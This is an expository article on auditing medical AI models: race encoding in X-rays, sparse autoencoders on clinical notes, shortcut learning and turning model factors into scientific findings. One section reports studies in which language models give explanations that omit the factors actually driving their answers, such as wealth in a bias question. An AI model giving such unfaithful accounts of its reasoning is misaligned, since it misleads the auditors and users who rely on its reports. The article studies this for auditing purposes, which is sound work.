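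A cruder option is to crop the image. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training. On images from a different hospital, the AUROC of a race probe fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic performance barely declined. On images from the original hospital, the probe did as well as before. Cropping was unlikely to remove much racial information, because that information is spread across the whole image.

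For chest X-rays, there is overwhelming evidence that networks encode race but only weak evidence that disease models use it. Most of the 2026 results concern linear classifiers on frozen networks. Hospitals often use networks whose inner layers were trained further on the task, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for those.

### Sparse autoencoders and race in clinical notes

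Probes and concept vectors require the tester to name the factor in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that splits a model's internal state into a large number of parts, most of them inactive at any moment:

$$a = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, a + b_d.$$

Training pushes $\hat h$ to match $h$ while keeping most entries of $a$ at zero. Researchers call each entry a *latent* and label it by reading the texts that activate it most. They can then test its influence by setting it to zero or raising it, then running the rest of the model from the altered state. If one latent represented only race, an auditor could set it to zero and see which decisions changed.

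Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried this on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model. They ran hospital discharge summaries through autoencoders with about 16,000 latents and looked for the latents that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In each model, the best latent had a label about African-American identity. That latent alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

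The latents' labels had to be interpreted carefully. One latent that a public database described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements. The "Black" latent responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but it also responded to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

Ahsan and Wallace then raised this latent while the models judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a latent for white patients had almost no effect. They interpret the increase as the effect of making a patient "more Black", but given the latent's other associations, raising it may also have made the patient seem more like someone with a history of gunshot wounds or prison. The comparison with the "white" latent can't separate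 this effect from that of race. The result shows that the latent affects the models' answers and that the association is an ugly one, but not how much of the effect comes from race.

Zeroing the latent worked well in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and zeroing the latent reduced it to 46%.

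More realistic tasks gave a different result. Ahsan and Wallace edited real notes to describe the same patient as either African-American or white, then asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a condition. The edit shifted the answers in every task. For uterine fibroids in the larger model, it multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.7, so the model clearly used the stated race. They then zeroed every latent with a race-related label, seven in one model and nine in the other. The racial difference didn't change in three of the five tests, and for fibroids it fell by only about a tenth. Zeroing race-related latents in five layers at once worked no better.

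Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, in complex notes, information about race may be more dispersed and mixed with clinical concepts. An auditor who relied on these latents alone would have cleared models that the paired notes show to be using race. The study covers one family of small models and notes from a single hospital, so improved autoencoders may do better. For now, sparse autoencoders are useful for finding suspicious associations that nobody thought to look for, but failing to find any does not reliably rule them out.

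### A language model's stated reasons

A language model's explanation of its answer can omit a factor that influenced it, so asking the model for its reasons doesn't replace measuring that influence. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5's explanations cited the candidates' skills and ages but never mentioned gender. Similarly, after Ahsan and Wallace raised the "Black" latent, none of the models' reasoning about belligerence contained a race-related term.

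Matton and colleagues measure how far a model's explanations match what moves its answers. Another language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or deleted. For each concept $C$, they compute two numbers. The *causal effect* is the average distance between the model's answers before and after the edit:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

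Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values of the concept, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as a reason. A question's *faithfulness* is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts, so a model scores well if it cites influential concepts often and uninfluential ones rarely.

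They tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 answers to each version of each question.

| Model | Faithfulness, social bias | Faithfulness, medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the uncertainty is large (for GPT-4o on social bias, the 90% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.86), so the order of the models means little. The individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the description of what the men were doing was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often picked the one who had asked for help. Wealth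 had by far the largest effect on its answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judging people by social group. In a medical question, Claude's answers depended most on the patient's mental state on arrival, but its explanations never mentioned this and always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

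A model's explanations can get a good overall score even if they rarely mention the factor an auditor cares about most. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, although wealth had a substantial effect on its answers and appeared in only 2% of its explanations. The score was high because the explanations cited the men's tasks, which had a slightly larger effect than wealth.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that we should expect such failures because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer. The paper also argues that existing tests may not suit these explanations, partly because asking for an explanation can itself change how well a model performs. That objection has some merit for tests that compare answers with and without an explanation, but less for the work of Matton and colleagues,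 who asked for an explanation every time.

Unfaithful explanations can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who read a model's explanation were better at predicting its answers to altered questions, though the size of the benefit depended on how the questions were altered. Such explanations may be enough for a doctor deciding when to double-check a model. But a US lender's rejection notice must state the actual principal reasons, so if a language model scored the application, the lender would have to edit the application and rerun the model to learn them.

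Developers can also train models to give more faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts a factor into a prompt, checks whether the answer changes, and rewards the model for mentioning the factor if and only if the answer changed. This penalises the model for citing a factor that had no effect as well as for omitting one that did. But the reward covers only the factors that someone thought to insert, so a model could learn to report those and still omit an untested proxy for race.

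## Checking whether an influential factor is an artefact of the data

A model can use a *shortcut*, a factor that predicts the label only because of how the data were collected. For example, a network that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes would do well on a hospital's archive, where many patients with collapsed lungs already had a tube when the X-ray was taken. It would do badly on new arrivals, who still need a diagnosis. Measuring the tube's influence would show that the network uses it, but someone would have to know how the tubes got into the X-rays to recognise that this is a mistake.

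Many shortcuts come from *confounding*, in which a third variable, such as the hospital, creates an association between a factor and the label. To check for shortcuts, an analyst can list rival explanations for the factor's influence, ask domain experts whether the direction of the effect makes sense, test the model on data from another site, and retrain it with the factor balanced or masked. All four checks are worth doing, because a shortcut can easily pass one or two.

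### Listing rival explanations

A list of possible sources of artefacts should cover who was tested, where, with what machine and after what treatment. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) gives examples of clues that doctors leave, such as ink circles around suspicious moles and measurement marks on ultrasound images. A patient with a Parkinson's tremor may also blur a brain scan by moving, so a network could detect the disease from the blur without learning anything about the brain.

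"Hospital" or "site" is too vague for this list. As *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) points out for brain scans, a site's signature covers the scanner, its settings and the people the centre recruited. Unlike differences between scanners, differences between patients may be relevant to a diagnosis.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this too, and worried about what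 else the networks might have learned. They chose logistic regression for use on patients.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. They trained an additive model with some pairwise terms on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), so using a model they could read did not reduce accuracy. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

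The explanation was that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. None of the 46 features records patients' treatment, so the model's data can't show how much intensive care and seeking care sooner each contributed. The explanation depends on what people knew about the hospitals, but it is still far more believable than the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

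The other curves showed more possible artefacts. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Risk was lower for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because all normal heart rates had been entered as zero, leaving no patients in that range. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the flat stretch for a medical finding.

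Experts can explain almost any pattern, though, so a plausible explanation should still be tested on another sample. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the predicted risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. They suggested that retirement might change people's activity or insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They also said that the second jump might be an artefact of the model, and proposed training on another sample to see whether it persisted.

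### Useful for an insurer, dangerous for a doctor

The asthma pattern was real. Whether it does any harm depends on what someone uses the model for, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 25% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care and 5% would die with it, and hospitals give it to 90% of them. Their death rate is then

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 7\%.$$

If 11% of other patients die, an accurate model will give patients with asthma a lower risk, because only 7% of them die. An insurer forecasting next year's deaths should use the 7%, which is P(death | asthma), provided that hospitals don't change how they treat asthma. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs the 25%, which is the risk without intensive care, or P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)) in the earlier notation for setting a value rather than observing it. If a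 hospital sent these patients home because of the 7%, more of them would die and the prediction would be wrong.

Caruana (2022) draws the same distinction in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. The original pneumonia model is correct for actuarial use, but it needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions.

Correcting the asthma term is difficult. Caruana and colleagues could set it to zero, which treats asthma as irrelevant, or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. With either change, doctors still wouldn't know how many patients with asthma would die without treatment, and it would be unethical to withhold care to find out. Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model might be worse than zeroing the term, because features such as wheezing could absorb part of asthma's effect, just as the insurer's X absorbed the effect of D.

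### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few X-rays of patients with the disease were available, and some developers took all their positive cases from one collection and all their negative cases from another. A network could then get every training case right by recognising which collection the X-ray came from.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained several networks on a dataset built like those in published papers. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospital systems, according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington.

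To find out what the networks had learned instead, DeGrave and colleagues used image generators and *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes in addition to the lungs and sometimes instead of them. The maps and the drop in accuracy are much stronger evidence together than separately. A drop could have many causes, and a few odd maps could be flukes. (Janizek warned that such a system might appear to behave well if one looked at only a handful of X-rays.)

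They also trained networks on a second dataset, which they expected to have less confounding because its images came from a single region. Accuracy still fell on external images, so drawing all the data from one region did not prevent the drop.

The usual remedy for a lopsided dataset is to balance it. An analyst can give each case with label y from source h the weight

$$w(y,h) = \frac{P(y)\,P(h)}{P(y,h)},$$

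which makes label and source independent in the weighted data. If hospital A contributes 80 sick and 20 healthy patients and hospital B the reverse, the sick patients at A get a weight of 0.625 and those at B get 2.5, so each group counts as 50. In the COVID-19 datasets, the number of positive cases from the negative source was zero. P(y,h) is then zero as well, and no weight can make up for patients who aren't there. Developers had to collect new images.

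Another way to check a dataset is to train a model that can use only the suspected shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for properties such as sharpness and contrast. If a detector can separate the positive images from the negative ones, any model trained on those images could use the same shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This check takes few resources and doesn't require data from a second hospital, but it covers only shortcuts for which somebody has built a detector.

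### What a test at another site can miss

Testing at other hospitals probably wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem. If those hospitals also sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, asthma would predict survival there too, and the model would pass. External tests catch shortcuts that differ between sites, such as a font on an X-ray, but miss those that come from standard medical practice, so a model that relies on chest tubes could also pass.

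A model can also fail at a new site without having used a shortcut. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* lists ordinary differences between laboratories, including the thickness of tissue sections, the stains and the patients. Any of these could reduce accuracy.

Brain scans are a well-studied example. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, took 4,167 MRI scans from 17 public datasets and converted them into lists of numbers in eight ways, mostly with frozen neural networks. They then trained a simple classifier to identify each scan's sequence, the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. All eight representations contained enough information to do this within a dataset, but most failed when the researchers trained the classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth.

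The classifier failed on the unseen dataset because the networks represented the difference between two sequences along different directions in different datasets, so a boundary that fitted 16 of them didn't fit the next. Luu and Tuchinov also tried to remove information about which dataset each scan came from, in case it was causing the classifier's errors. They used four methods, including LEACE, and none improved performance on the unseen dataset. Subtracting each dataset's average didn't help either, though it would have fixed the problem if each dataset had merely shifted as a whole.

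Recognising a scanner setting is much simpler than diagnosis, and disease models may fail for other reasons. But the result is a good reason not to treat every failure on external data as proof of a shortcut. The two networks pretrained on brain scans also transferred no better than an untrained one, while two pretrained on scans of many body parts did well, which gives little support to the common assumption that specialised training helps.

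### Current foundation models and the hospital signature

A more direct test is to control the strength of the shortcut in the training data, as in the earlier experiment on X-ray views. Researchers have recently done this with pathology *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on many tissue images. Developers usually freeze such a network and train a small classifier on its output, so a flaw in one foundation model can affect many products.

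There was already good reason to suspect the hospital. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found that ten models encoded these differences strongly. A simple classifier using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital with 99% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83%.

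They also found signs that the hospital an image came from affected predictions. They classified each image by the labels of the most similar images, and when the answer was wrong, they checked which hospital the misleading images came from. Among Phikon-v2's closest matches, more than 95% of the misleading images came from the same hospital as the image being classified, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the hospital made no difference.

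*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all of them. In one case described by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, a model labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because the tissue came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy samples.

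Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how an association between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides affects a classifier's accuracy. They used six foundation models and four collections of skin, breast and lung tissue slides, each with two diagnoses and two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed and raised the association in five steps from 0 to 1. Hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated in the test slides. A classifier that ignored the hospital should have been about equally accurate at every step, but accuracy generally fell as the association grew.

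At an association of 1, every slide with one diagnosis comes from one hospital, which is the same flaw as in the COVID-19 datasets. Few developers today would build a dataset like that on purpose, so the middle of the range matters more in practice. The experiment shows that classifiers will use the hospital signature if it helps them predict the diagnosis in the training data. Estimating the risk for a particular product also requires knowing how unevenly its developer's hospitals contributed each diagnosis.

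The choice of foundation model made a large difference. With one method of combining image patches, accuracy averaged over the range of associations and the four datasets was 85% for CONCH and 67% for Kaiko. CONCH and the runner-up, KEEP, had both learned from text as well as images. However, a low average could mean either that a classifier relied on the hospital or that it was poor at the task to begin with.

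Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that adjusts the average and spread of each hospital's data. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 set-ups. It helped in 9 of 12 set-ups on a dataset of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, but hurt in 11 of 12 on a dataset of breast tumours. As in the chest-tube example, the correction probably removed some information about the diagnosis along with the differences between hospitals. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that scanner and hospital variables may also reflect how ill patients are or how doctors referred them.

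Newer methods may do better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training made the output of every pathology model tested depend more on biology relative to the hospital, and that the models could still tell tissue classes apart almost as well.

### Discharge notes that gave away the answer

In text, a shortcut may be a sentence that already states the answer. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery, including 438 in which the patient went home the next day. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, to predict these cases from doctors' notes. They had filtered the notes by date, so the model's input should not have included anything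 written after the discharge decision.

They then computed Shapley values for the words in the training notes. The words that contributed most to a prediction of next-day discharge included "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Notes from the day of surgery often contained phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow". There was no problem with the dates, but the model's predictions were partly based on what a doctor had already planned.

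Cho and colleagues masked these words in the training notes and retrained the model with the same settings. They left the test notes unchanged.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of "next-day" predictions that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (average squared error of the predicted probabilities) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

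The retrained model missed more next-day discharges but made fewer false predictions, and its probabilities were more accurate. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied less on the giveaway words. That is plausible, and they also report much lower Shapley values for those words after retraining. But as they acknowledge, they didn't train a model with randomly chosen words masked, so masking any words might have made the model predict fewer discharges. A more direct check would be to add "likely home tomorrow" to a test note and compare how far each model's prediction moves.

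The masking may also have left discharge cues in the notes. A word was masked only if it had a high Shapley value and appeared on a list of discharge-related terms drawn up in advance, so any cue missing from the list would have stayed in. In the paper's example of a masked note, masking removes only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". A reader can still guess that the patient will go home soon, and a language model probably can too.

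The choice of notes may have introduced another shortcut. Cho and colleagues describe excluding notes from the day before discharge onwards for patients who stayed longer. Someone who went home on the fifth day after surgery could then have contributed notes from the third day, and any mention of the date would rule out a next-day discharge. Elsewhere, they describe all the inputs as notes from the day of surgery, which would avoid this problem. Researchers should settle such details when they list rival explanations, before anyone trains a model.

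As with asthma, whether the doctor's plan counts as an artefact depends on how the model is used. A manager who wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow would benefit from a model that uses the plan. But a surgeon who wants a second opinion on whether a patient is ready to leave would only get their own opinion back. The manager might not need the notes, since a model trained on procedure codes, demographics and other structured records had an AUROC of 0.95.

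### Why a sensible explanation is not enough

If a saliency map highlights the corner of an X-ray, something is probably wrong. A model can still be unsound when its map highlights the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a COVID-19 model by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs before classifying the image. The model's heat maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but further experiments showed signs of dataset bias.

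A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not which property of those parts mattered. An artefact can affect the same parts of the image as the disease. The sharpness of an X-ray is visible in the lungs as well as elsewhere, and a laboratory's stain colours the tumour cells themselves. A pathology model that identified the hospital from its stain's shade of pink could therefore produce a heat map centred on the tumour, which a pathologist would approve of.

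Masking part of the image can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to interpret a map of influential regions. If a model can still detect a lung disease with the lungs covered, it must be using something else, although that could include genuine signs of illness elsewhere in the body. *Mask of truth* (2024) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way. The accuracy figures showed no sign of a shortcut in images for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, but the researchers warn that one can be better hidden there. Masking a region can't expose a shortcut based on a property of the whole image, such as brightness or stain. For those, an analyst has to change the property itself or find data in which it isn't associated with the disease.

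## From an influential factor to a scientific finding

A factor that survives checks for shortcuts is still only something that a model uses. Showing that it is also a fact about patients or cells usually takes four steps. First, a model predicts something that experts could not predict from the same data. Second, someone analyses the model and names a candidate factor. Third, researchers measure that factor directly, without using the model. Fourth, they test it on new people or in an experiment. After the second step, researchers only have a description of what affects the model's output, so it is too early to announce a discovery.

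### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell men from women in photographs of the retina with an AUROC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists can't do this. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that the network's estimates were also off by an average of 3.3 years for age and 11 mmHg for systolic blood pressure, and that its AUROCs were about 0.7 for smoking and for heart complications. Sex is a good test case, even though nobody needs a retinal photograph to learn it, because the labels are reliable and any large collection of retinal photographs can be used to check a proposed factor.

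Saliency maps of the network highlighted only the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye, and the fovea, the spot with the sharpest vision. This left many possible explanations. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, list suggestions ranging from the thickness of the tissue behind the retina to traces of mascara. They trained their own network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, reached 82.9% accuracy, and began testing these suggestions.

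One guess was that the network used a patchy pattern in the light-sensitive cells. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave such a pattern. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they can't have the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 such people as female, so it was probably using something else.

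To find other candidates, Dieck and colleagues moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs, and covering the area around the fovea, at the centre of the macula, had one in about half. They marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of these areas barely separated the sexes. After looking through hundreds of images that the network had classified confidently, they noticed the blood vessels near the disc and found that the angles between the main vessels correlated with sex.

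They then taught the rule to 210 people in an online quiz. After 50 practice images with feedback, the participants averaged 54% on a test, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. Either the angle carries only a small part of the signal or people are bad at judging it by eye. Measuring the angle with software and fitting a model to that one number would show which.

Yamashita and colleagues had already done something similar. They fitted a regularised logistic regression to predict sex from measurements eye doctors already knew about, such as vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the colour around it. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, the model's AUROC was 0.78 in young adults. Women's discs were more oval, their images had more green and blue, and their upper artery ran closer to the fovea.

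Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues went furthest, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They used explanations of a neural network to form hypotheses, then tested these separately, and five held up. Men's eyes had longer vessel networks with more nodes and branches, more vessel coverage in one quadrant, and a darker area around the disc. The first three are probably not separate discoveries, since a longer vessel network will usually branch more. The fifth agrees with Yamashita's finding that women's images are brighter in green and blue, which is reassuring because the two teams had opposite starting points. Delavari and colleagues also trained 26 ophthalmologists to look for the new features, and they improved from chance by a large margin.

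Men's and women's retinas therefore seem to differ on average in their vessels and colour. The reason is less clear. If men have longer eyes, for example, some of these findings may reflect eye size. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* examines this by comparing a score built from retinal measurements with height and eye length among people on the Japanese island of Kumejima. The known differences also don't fully account for the original network's performance. The gap between 0.78 and 0.97 comes partly from studying different people and using much smaller datasets, but it is large enough to suggest that some of the signal is still unidentified.

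A sex difference would matter more if it changed how doctors treat a disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the same group looked for differences in how diabetes damages the eyes of men and women. They used 2,967 photographs from men and women matched for age, ethnicity and severity, which rules out those factors as explanations for any difference found.

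### Edited images and an expert panel

Covering part of an image with a grey square shows only where a network's signal is, so in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) edited images with a generative model instead. They trained classifiers for eight tasks on photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays, and kept only those with an AUROC above about 0.8. For each one, they searched an image generator for single adjustments that often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then looked at the edited images and discussed what had changed and why it might matter.

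Many of the changes were signs that doctors already knew. For example, wider retinal veins raised the predicted chance that someone smoked, and narrower arteries raised the predicted chance of high blood pressure. These matches are good evidence that the method can find real signs, but most of what this study found about cardiovascular risk in the retina was already known.

Other changes were artefacts. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, presumably because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris that becomes more common with age, lowered the predicted chance of poor blood sugar control, even though blood sugar also tends to rise with age. The panel suspected that the older people in the photographs were unusually healthy, because the photographs came from a screening programme that referred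 its sickest patients elsewhere.

Perhaps the most interesting candidate was a pale eyelid margin, which raised the predicted chance of poor sugar control. The panel suggested damage to the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes, as an explanation. Lang and colleagues didn't measure eyelid colour separately or examine anyone's glands, so this is still a hypothesis, though it would be fairly cheap to test.

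One chest X-ray result is a good reason to insist on such tests. Raising the collarbones in an image lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel expected the opposite, because collarbones tend to sit higher in X-rays taken at the bedside and Black patients are in hospital more often. It then considered two possible explanations, the overrepresentation of white patients among such images in the dataset and the curvature of patients' spines, but left the question open. If a panel could explain a result in either direction, its explanation adds little evidence.

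### Knee pain that X-ray grades miss

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade on the standard Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Either the cause is outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale misses something inside the knee. The second explanation was plausible because the scale was developed decades ago from studies of white British populations.

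In 2021, researchers tested this by training a network to predict the patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 X-rays and evaluated it on 11,320 from 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, against 10% for the grade, but a weak predictor of individual pain can still be informative about the difference between groups.

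The network may have recognised race. If it added a few points of predicted pain for every patient it classified as Black, adjusting for its score would shrink the gap even if nothing in the knee explained the pain. The researchers found that the score still predicted pain within each racial group, so the network did not learn only race, but it may have learned race as well as something about the knee.

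Another experiment in the same study is more convincing. To test whether diverse training data mattered, the researchers trained a network without any Black patients. It accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the standard grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times. The researchers concluded that diversity helps. But the network trained without Black patients could hardly have learned that they report more pain, so its result, roughly a fifth of the gap, is the safer estimate of what the grade misses or mismeasures in the knee. Some or all of the rest may also reflect real differences in the knee.

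Nobody has identified the factor. The standard grade and the other features that radiologists commonly score explained 73% of the variation in the network's score, and the source of the rest is unknown. It might include an effect of pain itself, if people with sore knees stand differently during the X-ray. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) also trained networks to predict pain, from more than 50,000 knee X-rays, but they used the same national study of osteoarthritis, so they did not test the finding on new patients.

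### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The biotechnology company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters, on these fragments and on DNA from cells. A classifier that used Pleiades's output could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with Prima Mente to find out what the classifier was using.

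They expected it to be methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the network's internal state, but nine latents in a sparse autoencoder accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This would be less striking if most of the autoencoder's other latents did too. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, but Goodfire found no systematic work on them in Alzheimer's disease.

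The team then computed seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, without using Pleiades, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They drew 100 resamples of the training data, which came from a cohort of 81 people, and kept the 11 features that their procedure selected in at least 90 of the resamples. They fitted a logistic regression to these features and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort.

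| Features in the simple model | AUROC in the separate cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The test narrowly supports the claim that fragment length carries some information about Alzheimer's disease in a second group of people, since the interval for length begins at 0.56. Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other kinds of feature. That may be true, but 25 people are too few to show it, and the intervals for length and methylation overlap over much of their range.

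The same classifier did no better than guessing on a Parkinson's dataset (0.51), which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The classifier would probably also fail on Parkinson's if it had learned a difference in how clinics handled the blood of patients and controls. That explanation is less likely, though, because the same difference would have had to recur in the second Alzheimer's cohort.

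Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major discovery in natural science to come from studying a foundation model's internals. That claim is premature. The longer, more careful write-up acknowledges that fragment length might correlate with a confounder and that establishing a mechanism would take experiments. Goodfire reports that validation in larger cohorts is under way, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

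| Case | Candidate factor | Measured without the model? | Tested on other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from the retina | Vessel length, branching and angles; colour near the disc | Yes | Yes, and several differences held up |
| Blood sugar from the outer eye | Pale eyelid margins | No | No |
| Knee pain from X-rays | None named | Not possible yet | Only on other patients in the same study |
| Alzheimer's disease from blood DNA | Fragment length | Yes | Yes, on 25 people |

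### Whether scientists need to interpret deep networks at all

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that scientists can learn from models that outperform them, and that explanations combined with causal reasoning can extract mechanisms from such models. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) are sceptical of most explanation methods but think they can be useful in fields like drug discovery. An explanation there doesn't guarantee that a connection exists, but it helps scientists decide what to try first, and laboratory experiments will expose the mistakes.

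Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, doubts that interpreting deep networks is a worthwhile route to scientific findings. Scientists can already write down competing hypotheses as simple models, fit each one to measured variables, and see which predicts new data best. This method works, and it requires running the models but not looking inside a deep network. Shen argues that deep networks tend to learn shortcuts, so interpreting one may reveal only those shortcuts. Researchers often respond by building prior knowledge into the network, which in Shen's view leads back to comparing explicit hypotheses.

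The eyeliner result is an example of what Shen worries about. Shen's method also did well on the retina, where Yamashita and colleagues identified the vessel angles from existing anatomical knowledge, without interpreting a network. Dieck and colleagues needed a network, thousands of hand-drawn boxes and extensive examination of photographs to reach a similar finding.

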